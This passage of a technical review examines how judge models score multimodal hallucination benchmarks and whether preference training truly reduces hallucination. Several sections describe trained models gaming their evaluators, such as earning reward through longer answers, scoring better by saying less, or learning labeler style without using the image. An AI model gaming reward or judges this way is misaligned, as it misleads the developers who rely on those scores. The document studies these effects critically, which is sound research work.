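estimate = people's rate on the checked answers + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the checked answers).

Suppose people find hallucinations in 12 of the 100 checked answers, and the judge flags 19 of those 100 but only 17% of all answers. The checked answers seem slightly worse than average, so the estimate should come down. With λ at 0.45, it falls by 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 points, to 11.1%. The method picks the λ that minimizes random error, and for a useless judge that λ is close to zero. In this example, the margin of error is about ±5 points, the same as if people had checked 145 answers without a judge.

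### When a judge's errors depend on the model

Reusing one pair of error rates for every model is risky because a judge may find some models harder to grade. Suppose that it catches 80% of the hallucinated answers from both model A and model B, but clears 85% of A's sound answers and 95% of B's. This could happen if A adds true details that the judge's reference doesn't mention. A has a true rate of 10%, and B has a true rate of 15%. The judge reports

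- 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 21.5% for A
- 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 16.3% for B

A is better by five points but appears worse by five.

A single figure for how often the judge agrees with people would not reveal the problem. The table compares this judge with two others, assuming equal numbers of answers from A and B. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for luck, is

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

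| Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa | Score for A (true rate 10%) | Score for B (true rate 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears 90% of sound answers from both | 88.8% | 0.58 | 17.0% | 20.5% |
| Clears 85% of A's and 95% of B's | 88.6% | 0.57 | 21.5% | 16.3% |
| Clears every answer | 87.5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The three judges have almost the same agreement, although one of them detects nothing. Kappa separates that judge from the other two, but it is almost the same for the judge that ranks the models correctly and the one that reverses their order. Only separate error rates for each model would distinguish those two.

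Correcting both scores with the judge's average error rates makes the reversal worse. Averaged across the two models, the second judge flags 80% of hallucinated answers and passes about 90% of sound ones. Putting those averages into the formula gives hallucination rates of 16.3% for A and 8.7% for B, so B's false lead grows from 5.3 points to 7.5. With the judge's separate error rates for each model, the formula recovers the true rates of 10% for A and 15% for B.

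Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data, though only for text. Two judge models marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
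| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges wrongly put Qwen well ahead of Gemma, so using a second judge would not have revealed the error. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's answers. Applying the same correction to both models made the error much larger. Correcting each model separately with the formula gave intervals too wide to be useful, and PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead.

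The judges did better on mathematics questions, where their error rates did not clearly differ between the two models. They still put Gemma about four points behind, although the models were virtually tied. A leaderboard whose top models are within a few points of each other could therefore rank them in the wrong order even if its judge passes a check for bias.

### How often judges agree with people

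In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with people only 61% to 67% of the time on two early sets of preference pairs, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that the best result published with VL-RewardBench was 67.2%, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), that benchmark covers six areas, including knowledge, reasoning and safety, and has 4,711 public pairs.

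Later judges did better. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports scores of 70.5% on VL-RewardBench and 82.4% on Multimodal RewardBench for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The VL-RewardBench figure is an average over task types, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier 67.2%, which counts every pair equally. Small differences between judges can also be due to chance. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* calculates that confirming its own judge's margin over GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench would take 13 times as many pairs as the released benchmark contains.

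*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2026) is a harder test with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three involve judging generated images: creating an image from text, editing an image, and writing text with images in it. The fourth, in which the judge compares answers that reason about images, is closest to what hallucination benchmarks require.

| Judge | Average of the four tasks | Reasoning about images |
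|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 51.9% |

As a judge, GPT-4o does barely better than guessing on the reasoning task, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it is no longer suitable for evaluating the best models. By comparison, people agreed with each other on 95.6% of pairs in the three image-generation tasks.

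The way Hu and colleagues chose the pairs widens this gap between judges and people, because it removed pairs that are easy for judges and pairs that are hard for people. For the image-generation tasks, nine judge models compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers removed pairs if the ratings were far apart, the average was close to the middle, or the majority vote was a tie. That left about half of the pairs that people had rated.

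On an ordinary mix of answers, judges would probably score higher and people lower. For example, if the first step removed half of all pairs, and a judge was right on 76% of the pairs it kept and 95% of those it removed, the judge's accuracy on the original mix would be 85.5%. But the filter also discarded pairs on which nearly all the judges made the same mistake, which helped their scores.

The nine judges that chose the pairs included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but not Gemini 3 Pro. This may have given Gemini 3 Pro a slight advantage on the image-generation tasks, because the filter kept pairs on which the nine judges disagreed. It can't explain the model's larger lead on the reasoning task, because the researchers built those pairs without the filter. Three people checked each answer's reasoning, and the researchers then paired an answer that all three considered sound with one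 that had a wrong result or flawed reasoning.

On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model, and the other leading judges showed the same pattern. That is reassuring for leaderboards, which compare different models. But on the reasoning task, where some answers include sketches or other images, all the judges favored answers with images. GPT-5 chose correctly in 88.2% of pairs when only the better answer had an image, but in only 38.9% when only the worse one did.

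This is a real case in which a judge's error rate depends on the kind of answer. If a model that draws sketches and a model that doesn't each gave the better answer half the time, GPT-5 would award the sketching model about 75% of the wins. Gemini 3 Pro, which was about 18 points more accurate when the sketching model's answer was better, would award it just under 60%. Zou and colleagues found a preference for more informative answers, which could distort rankings in the same way.

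No one appears to have published results on this benchmark for closed models newer than Gemini 3 Pro. *MJ1* reports that a model trained specifically as a judge, with only 3 billion active parameters, has a higher average than Gemini 3 Pro. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tested a newer general model, GPT-5.4, on a different task. Judges answered checklist questions about generated images, and people answered 5,924 of the same questions. GPT-5.4 matched the majority human answer 85.4% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 85.3% (kappa 0.64), and Qwen3-VL-32B 80.0%. Checklist questions are narrower than choosing the better of two answers, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 is a better judge than those in the table.

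### Ranking answers and scoring them

A judge that can usually pick the better of two answers may still score each one inaccurately. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score 5,717 answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges' scores matched a person's exactly in 32% to 34% of cases and were within one point in 70% to 76%.

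These figures are even weaker than they look, because people gave a 4 more often than any other score. A program that gave every answer a 4 would match the human score 31% of the time and come within one point 76% of the time. The judges' scores correlate with the human scores at 0.30 to 0.46, so they do contain some information, but the rate of exact agreement barely reflects it.

The table gives the average score from each judge for answers with the same human score.

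| Human score | Number of answers | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 641 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 707 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1,263 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 1,791 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 1,314 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

All three judges scored weak answers too high and excellent ones too low. Phi-4 scored the best answers only about one point above the worst, when the difference should have been four points. Its average score was only 0.08 points too high, because the two kinds of error nearly canceled out. Some benchmarks, such as MMHal-Bench, count every answer that scores below a cut-off as hallucinated. A judge with these errors would score some of the worst answers above the cut-off.

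Rankings can survive this if the judge compresses every model's scores in the same way.

To see how much a single score reveals, Kumar and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction:

1. They randomly divided the answers into two halves.
2. On the first half, they compared the probabilities that the judge gave to each possible score with the score that a person gave.
3. From this comparison, they worked out how wide a range around each predicted score had to be to include the human score 90% of the time.
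4. They applied these ranges to the second half and checked that about 90% of the human scores fell inside.

On the 1-to-5 scale, the widest possible range is four points. The average range was 2.85 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4. A typical score from these judges therefore rules out very little, since a range from 2 to 5 covers everything from a poor answer to an excellent one.

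The ranges also varied by task. LLaVA-Critic's ranges averaged 2.08 points on questions about image aesthetics and 3.50 on questions about infographics. On chart questions, its ranges were wide, averaging 3.08 points, but its scores had their highest correlation with human judgments, 0.51. The paper's title refers to this contrast, though a correlation of 0.51 is modest even for ranking answers.

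Some of the disagreement may come from the human scores, because only one person rated each answer. A strict rater might give a 1 to an answer most people would give a 2 or 3, and a lenient rater might give a top score to an answer most people would score lower. Even a perfect judge would then seem to score the worst answers too high and the best ones too low. Without a second rater, there is no way to tell how much of the pattern in the table comes from the judges.

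LLaVA-Critic did far better on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with scores averaged over at least three people. Its average range narrowed from 3.05 points to 0.68, and its correlation with people rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Kumar and colleagues credit the cleaner labels and the better-defined task, but both changed at once, so their comparison can't separate the two effects. These changes weren't enough for every judge, since Phi-4's correlation on Polaris was only 0.13. Collecting several more human ratings for the original answers and measuring the ranges again would be a fairer test of the labels.

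### What happens when the judge changes

Benchmarks often stay in use longer than their judges, since companies retire old models and researchers switch to better or cheaper ones. A new judge can change every score even when the answers stay the same. Suppose a paper reports a hallucination rate of 24% for a model with a true rate of 20%, using the judge that catches 80% of hallucinated answers and clears 90% of sound ones. A year later, another team tests a better model, with a true rate of 15%, using a judge that catches 95% and clears 85%. The better model scores 27%, so a reader comparing the two papers would conclude that it hallucinates more.

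Cui and colleagues warn that published scores are not directly comparable because papers use different judges and scoring rules. When they tested their training method on MMHal-Bench in November 2026, they reran eleven earlier methods and scored them all in the same way. The judge was Qwen3.8-flash, which is newer than the original GPT-4 but also read only text. Their method had a hallucination rate of 27.1%, compared with 31.3% for MED, the best of the eleven, and 54.2% for VCD, the contrastive decoding method.

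Even when the same judge scores everything, the lead over MED is only four of the 96 answers and could easily be due to chance. The methods also build on different models, as Cui and colleagues note, so the ranking doesn't show which works best on any one model.

Their judge also belongs to the same Qwen family as the model they trained. A judge may score related models too highly, and a developer can check for this by comparing its errors on related and unrelated models. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* did this for a judge from the same company as one of the four models it tested. The judge's net error was almost identical for that model and the other three. The result applies only to that judge and task, but it shows that the check is feasible.

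If researchers publish the models' answers along with the scores, later teams can score the same answers with a new judge. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how much of a difference between two papers comes from the judge. This is useful even when the judge's name hasn't changed, because companies sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it.

### Why a good judge on one test may fail on another

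Judges rank differently on different benchmarks, so a developer can't choose the best judge from a single test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three text benchmarks. MT-Bench tests agreement with experts' preferences, JudgeBench tests whether a judge picks the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench has pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench.

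Part of this movement comes from how close the judges were on MT-Bench, where kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Still, Llama and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar kappas on MT-Bench (0.47 and 0.51) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.28 and 0.84). Predicting what people like is evidently a different skill from spotting errors, and a hallucination benchmark needs a judge that can spot errors. Norman and colleagues warn against applying their findings to judges of images without further tests.

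They also argue that plain agreement makes judges look much better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of that difference. If it is one third, as they assume, 84.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.77. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, because their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties and kappa apparently includes them. Anyone reporting either number should therefore state how they handled ties.

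Norman and colleagues also found judges that were consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.99. But it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. It chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring either model, but many of the verdicts will then cancel out and won't show which answer is better.

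### Why adding judges helps less than it seems

Some researchers take the majority verdict of a panel of judges. If three judges are each right 92% of the time and err independently, the majority should be right about 98% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested such a panel on text, using GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their majority was right only 93.3% of the time because they tended to make the same mistakes.

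The researchers express this as an effective number of judges,

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full, and if it is 1, the whole panel is worth one judge. For the three leading models, ρ was 0.56, so the panel was worth about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5.

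Treating every vote as separate evidence can make a difference look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of random sets of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the ten judges clearly preferred one side. For one category of questions, 28% of the sets gave a statistically significant result when each vote counted separately but not when each pair counted once. The share was 22% for questions about factual accuracy and at most 2% for two other categories, one of which was mathematics.

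Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent, but it didn't always improve the verdicts. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that combining the probabilities from their three image judges gave wider, less precise ranges than using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at 3.14 points compared with 2.85.

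Panels can also be wrong much more often than this. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found that the majority vote of six judges was wrong on 19% of items in HaluEval, a test of detecting hallucinations in text. On Chatbot Arena data, the majority vote of 17 judges differed from the human vote 34% of the time. Not all of that 34% is judge error, since people often disagree about which answer is better.

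Ba and colleagues developed a score that predicts which verdicts are likely to be wrong, based on how uncertain the judges are, how well each judge's confidence fits the others' verdicts, and how much the verdicts change with the wording or order. In the half of HaluEval items that this score rated least likely to be wrong, the judges' majority verdict was wrong 7.9% of the time. A simpler measure of the judges' uncertainty did almost as well, at 8.1%. Either could help a developer decide which answers people should check, but would miss some of the judges' confident mistakes. If every judge wrongly flags the same true details in model A's answers, the panel will rank A below B, just as a single judge would.

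### What a report should state

Fiedler and Norman and colleagues both propose checklists for reporting results from judge models. For a hallucination benchmark, the most useful details are

- the exact version of the judge and the dates of the test
- the full prompt, the scoring scale and any cut-off
- whether the judge saw the image, a reference answer or both
- how many answers people checked, how the researchers chose them, and how often two people agreed
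- the share of hallucinated answers caught and of sound answers cleared, separately for each model and with margins of error
- the scores before and after any correction

People checking the answers should not see the judge's verdict, because it may influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the verdict.

Separate error rates are expensive to measure with random samples. If a model hallucinates in 10% of its answers, people have to check about 1,000 to find 100 hallucinated ones. It is cheaper to check 100 answers that the judge flagged and 100 that it cleared. The true rate is then

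h = measured rate × share of flagged answers that people confirm + (1 − measured rate) × share of cleared answers in which people find a hallucination.

For model A in the earlier example, the judge flags 21.5% of answers. People would confirm about 37% of the flagged answers and find hallucinations in about 2.5% of the cleared ones, so the estimated hallucination rate is 0.215 × 0.37 + 0.785 × 0.025, or 10%. For model B, they would confirm about 74% of the flagged answers and find hallucinations in 3.6% of the cleared ones, which gives an estimate of 15%. The difference between 37% and 74% would show that the judge's errors differ between the two models.

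With 200 checked answers per model, the margin of error is a little over three points for each. That is just small enough to show that A is probably better than B, although the judge ranked B higher. A lead of one or two points would take thousands of checked answers to confirm.

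## Whether gains from preference training mean fewer hallucinations

Developers also use benchmark scores to decide whether a new training method reduces hallucination. Many of these methods use preference pairs, and papers on them often report that a model's hallucination rate fell by half or more. The rate could fall because the model interprets images more accurately, but also because it says less, writes in a style the judge scores higher, or has learned which wording tends not to be marked as hallucination.

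### How researchers make the pairs

The most expensive pairs come from people. Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers to choose between two answers. For *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues instead asked annotators to rewrite the false parts of an answer. The original becomes the rejected answer and the corrected version the preferred one, so the two differ only in the corrected parts. The researchers collected about 1,400 such pairs. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects.

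A model can also do the labeling. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer the same prompt several times. A language model split each answer into separate claims, for example that a clock reads about 11:20. A labeling model then answered a yes-or-no question about each claim. The answer with fewer rejected claims became the preferred one. People found the preferred answer at least as good as the other in 96.7% of these pairs, compared with 66.7% when the labeling model graded whole answers.

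The cheapest method is to take a good answer and spoil it. POVID, a set of such pairs, adds invented details to standard answers.

### What direct preference optimization does

Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on their pairs and then trained LLaVA to earn high rewards. Most later methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For an image m, a question q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

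loss = −log σ(β·log[π(y⁺ | m, q) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | m, q)] − β·log[π(y⁻ | m, q) ÷ π₀(y⁻ | m, q)]).

- **π** is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer.
- **π₀** is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before training.
- **The first logarithm** measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become, and the second does the same for the rejected answer.
- **β**, often 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
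- **σ** is the squeezing function used for reward models.

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. It also falls to 0.63 if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios.

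Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found that the preferred answer often does become less likely during training. Their variant of DPO adds a term that discourages this. It also adds a second term, which keeps the answer the same and changes the image:

image loss = −log σ(β·log[π(y⁺ | m, q) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | m, q)] − β·log[π(y⁺ | m′, q) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | m′, q)]),

where m′ is a random crop of less than 20% of the picture. In ordinary DPO, the model can lower the loss by learning which wording people prefer, whatever the picture shows. Here the wording is identical on both sides, so the model has to respond to some difference between the images.

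### The reported gains

The table gives the main results for three early methods and a recent one. Object HalBench measures the share of detailed descriptions that contain an invented object, as the per-caption version of CHAIR does. For MHumanEval, people check answers to 146 questions for any kind of hallucination, with 50 questions from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench.

| Method and model | Benchmark | Scored by | Before | After |
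|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, LLaVA-7B | MMHal-Bench, mean score | GPT-4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| RLHF-V, Muffin | Object HalBench | COCO labels | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| RLHF-V, Muffin | MHumanEval | People | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench | COCO labels | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | GPT-4 | 63.5% | 32.3% |
| RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B | MHumanEval | People | 67.1% | 44.5% |
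| VIGIL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE, adversarial F1 | Fixed answers | 80.5 | 86.9 |
| VIGIL, InternVL2.5-26B | AMBER, descriptions with an invented object | Object labels | 31.2% | 22.3% |

Sun and colleagues report that their model, LLaVA-RLHF, improves on other models by 60% on MMHal-Bench. In their own breakdown, preference training accounts for a modest part of this gain. Better supervised training data raised the 7B model's score from 1.3 to 1.8. Adding ordinary preference training left that score at 1.8, though it raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, which measures general answer quality, from 86.3 to as much as 93.4. Sun and colleagues explain that the model had learned to earn higher scores from the reward model by giving longer answers. The MMHal-Bench score reached 2.1 only when they gave the reward model extra facts, such as human-written captions, and penalized wrong choices and long answers.

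Supervised data also explains part of RLHF-V's gain. Training Muffin on an ordinary set of questions and answers about images lowered its human-rated hallucination rate from 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the total improvement. This training did not reduce the share of answers with invented objects, so the fall in that share from 33.6% to 21.9% came from the preference pairs.

Human raters found much smaller improvements than those measured by the automatic test. RLHF-V and RLAIF-V cut hallucinations by 76% and 81% on Object HalBench, but by only 26% and 34% in the human ratings. The raters also counted errors in number and position, and two thirds of their questions came from MMHal-Bench, so the gap doesn't mean that Object HalBench was wrong. But someone who read only the larger figures would expect a far more reliable model than the raters found.

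VIGIL, the 2026 method by Xiao and colleagues, adds a penalty for "blind confidence" to DPO. The model computes the probability of the preferred answer twice, once normally and once with the text cut off from the image, and training rewards a gap between the two probabilities. Ordinary DPO on the same data got an F1 of 82.8 on the POPE questions and a hallucination rate of 29.8% on AMBER, so most of the gains in the table depend on VIGIL's additions. The MMHal-Bench results are harder to use because the paper gives scores such as 46.0 for a benchmark normally scored from 0 to 6, and hallucination "rates" of 2 to 3, which can't be fractions and would be implausibly low as percentages.

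### Saying less

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that invented objects become more common toward the end of a caption, so a model can improve its score by stopping early. The shorter caption would mention fewer of the objects in the image, and *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) is about diagnosing and restoring this coverage in preference-trained models.

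AMBER's Cover score can show whether a training method has this drawback. The table uses results that Wang, Zhou and colleagues collected. Silkie is a set of 80,000 pairs that GPT-4V labeled, and the DPO and mDPO rows use 10,000 of them. The last column estimates how many objects a model invents for every 100 labeled objects in the images. The formula is coverage × c ÷ (1 − c), where c is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. The result is approximate because AMBER averages its scores over descriptions.

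| Model | Labeled objects mentioned | Mentioned objects that are invented | Invented per 100 labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 75.6% | 9.8% | 8.2 |
| Bunny-3B with DPO | 74.1% | 7.9% | 6.4 |
| Bunny-3B with mDPO | 67.4% | 4.9% | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8% | 7.4% | 4.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO | 55.1% | 6.5% | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with mDPO | 52.4% | 4.4% | 2.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 53.2% | 6.6% | 3.8 |
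| Qwen-VL-Chat with Silkie | 55.8% | 5.4% | 3.2 |

After mDPO training, Bunny mentioned about five fewer invented objects and eight fewer real ones for every 100 labeled objects. That could be a sensible trade for someone who needs accuracy, but the reduction could also come from leaving out anything doubtful. LLaVA's result is more impressive because with mDPO it mentioned about 40% fewer invented objects and slightly more real ones, which omission can't explain. Silkie training also reduced invented objects while increasing coverage of real ones, though by less.

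*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from comparing ways of reducing hallucination in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Hallucination and coverage on AMBER rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.70. No method both lowered the error rate and made descriptions more informative, although two reduced hallucination without lowering recall (here, the share of present objects that a caption mentions). At least one method, AGLA, involves no training, so the result is weaker evidence about preference training than the comparison above.

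Caution can improve MMHal-Bench scores too. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to mark phrases it was unsure of. When the probability of the "unsure" marker passes a threshold, the model goes back and rewrites the phrase. The researchers could lower the threshold without changing the model's weights, so the method shows the effect of caution by itself, though it isn't preference training.

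| Measure | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER, labeled objects mentioned | 52.2% | 26.9% |
| AMBER, descriptions with an invented object | 30.4% | 10.2% |
| MMHal-Bench, mean score | 2.56 | 3.28 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 47% | 30% |
| HaloQuest, questions with too little information | 26.9% | 58.8% |
| HaloQuest, visually difficult questions | 31.5% | 18.7% |

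With the lower threshold, the model mentioned half as many objects and did much worse on visually difficult questions in HaloQuest, a test of open-ended answers. Its MMHal-Bench score still rose by 0.72, nearly as much as LLaVA-RLHF's entire gain, partly because many MMHal-Bench questions contain false assumptions and the right answer is to reject them.

The mDPO results show a similar pattern. Bunny's mean score on MMHal-Bench rose from 2.11 to 2.96, and about half of that gain came from the 12 questions about absent objects, where its score rose from 0.83 to 4.17. Its score on questions about attributes, such as color and shape, fell from 3.92 to 3.08, though with so few questions of each type, this drop could be chance. The overall gain seems due more to an increased tendency to challenge the question than to a general improvement in vision.

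To control for length, RLAIF-V removed pairs until preferred and rejected answers differed by less than one word on average. But when the trained model's DPO reward was used to pick the best of 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than usual. Averaging the reward over the length of the answer made them 3.9 words longer than usual instead. Even with matched word counts, training can favor vague answers, because the labeling method subtracts points for false claims and gives none for true ones. "Several things are on the table" therefore risks losing fewer points than an equally long list of those things.

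### When the labeler resembles the judge

If one company's models both label the training pairs and score the results, the trained model may learn to write in the style that those models rate highly. GPT-4V labeled Silkie's pairs. GPT-4, the usual judge for MMHal-Bench, comes from the same developer and probably rates some of the same traits highly.

The available results show no clear sign that GPT-4, as a judge, favors the Silkie-trained model. In results collected by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, Silkie training lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's hallucination rate by 6.2 points according to GPT-4 and by 6.9 points according to people. The human figure is a difference of ten answers out of 146, so it could be due to chance, and a moderate bias in GPT-4's judgments would be hard to detect in samples this small.

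The overlap also can't explain why mDPO beats DPO. Both used the same labels, so any benefit from matching GPT-4's preferences should have gone to both. Domain experts compared the two Bunny models' answers on MMHal-Bench and rated mDPO's as equal or better in 89% of cases.

RLAIF-V avoids this overlap by using LLaVA-NeXT as its labeler. People found hallucinations in 44.5% of the trained model's answers and 53.4% of LLaVA-NeXT's. A model that had only learned its labeler's habits should not have hallucinated less than the labeler. In another experiment, OmniLMM-12B labeled its own answers, and its human-rated hallucination rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. Evidently, a model can check one claim at a time more easily than it can avoid errors while writing a long answer.

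Overlap is harder to trace when developers use the labels to train a reward model instead of training on them directly. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran their standard experiments on about 200,000 pairs from several sources. GPT-4V labeled one source, VL-Feedback. Another, MM-RLHF, comes from the same project as one of the benchmarks they use to test reward models. A developer who trains with such a reward model and then uses a GPT model as judge may not realize that related models supplied some of the labels.

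### Learning from the text alone

Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of Bunny on the same 10,000 pairs, one with the images and one without. The version without images scored about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. The images in the pairs therefore contributed little or nothing to the gain from ordinary DPO, which was small, from 2.11 to 2.28.

Preference training on text alone can still reduce hallucination. A model could learn to question false assumptions or to avoid guessing at names, which would help users. But it would be no better at recognizing what is in an image, such as whether a motorcycle has a rider.

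Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found the same weakness in reward models. They trained a separate version of InternVL2-8B on pairs from each of VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, then tested each version on new pairs from its own source and from the other two. The table shows accuracy on the same source when the reward model had images in both training and testing, and when it had them in neither.

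| Source of pairs | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

POVID's invented details often have little to do with the question, so a model can spot the answer that contains them by their irrelevance. The reward model trained on POVID got all of POVID's own test pairs right but only 47.8% of the pairs from one of the other sources, slightly worse than guessing. Across all three reward models, accuracy fell from 91.4% on the source each was trained on to 68.1% on the others. Length explains little of this, because the text-only models did only slightly worse when the researchers balanced the test pairs so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter.

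The RLHF-V row is more surprising, because Yu, Yao and colleagues expected their corrections to avoid such superficial patterns. The two answers in each pair are identical except for the corrected parts, yet a model without the image could usually tell which answer had been corrected. It may have recognized implausible details, or the style of the human annotators. An experiment with RLAIF-V supports the second explanation. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with ones written by people, the share of the trained model's descriptions with an invented object rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the human answers were of higher quality. They suspect that the model had learned shallow differences in style.

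Li, Wen and colleagues measured how much a reward model depends on text by splitting each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only model got right and pairs that it got wrong. The ordinary reward model, which could see the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. That gap probably overstates its dependence on text, because the second group is likely to be harder in general and to include more wrong labels. The researchers then trained a text-only model alongside the reward model and gave more weight to pairs that the text-only model got wrong. This raised accuracy on the unfamiliar test sets from 68.1% to 78.5%, so the training pairs contained visual information that ordinary training had neglected.

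Relying on text isn't always a shortcut, because some skills, such as recognizing faulty reasoning, don't require a picture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that adding preference pairs with no images improved their reward models' judgments of answers about images.

### Evidence that training can improve grounding

The best evidence comes from methods that force the model to use the image. Removing the image term from mDPO lowered Bunny's MMHal-Bench score from 2.96 to 2.36 and raised the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 27.0% to 40.3%.

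The result depends on the choice of second image. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a random unrelated picture instead of a crop, the share was 40.7%, as if the image term had almost no effect. The model can reject an unrelated picture without examining any details. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) warns that even synthetic images can differ in overall style, which the model can learn to use as a shortcut. Its method edits images to make subtler contrasts and shows the model both versions together. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) instead arranges training examples by the strength of their visual evidence, and reports gains on both hallucination and general benchmarks.

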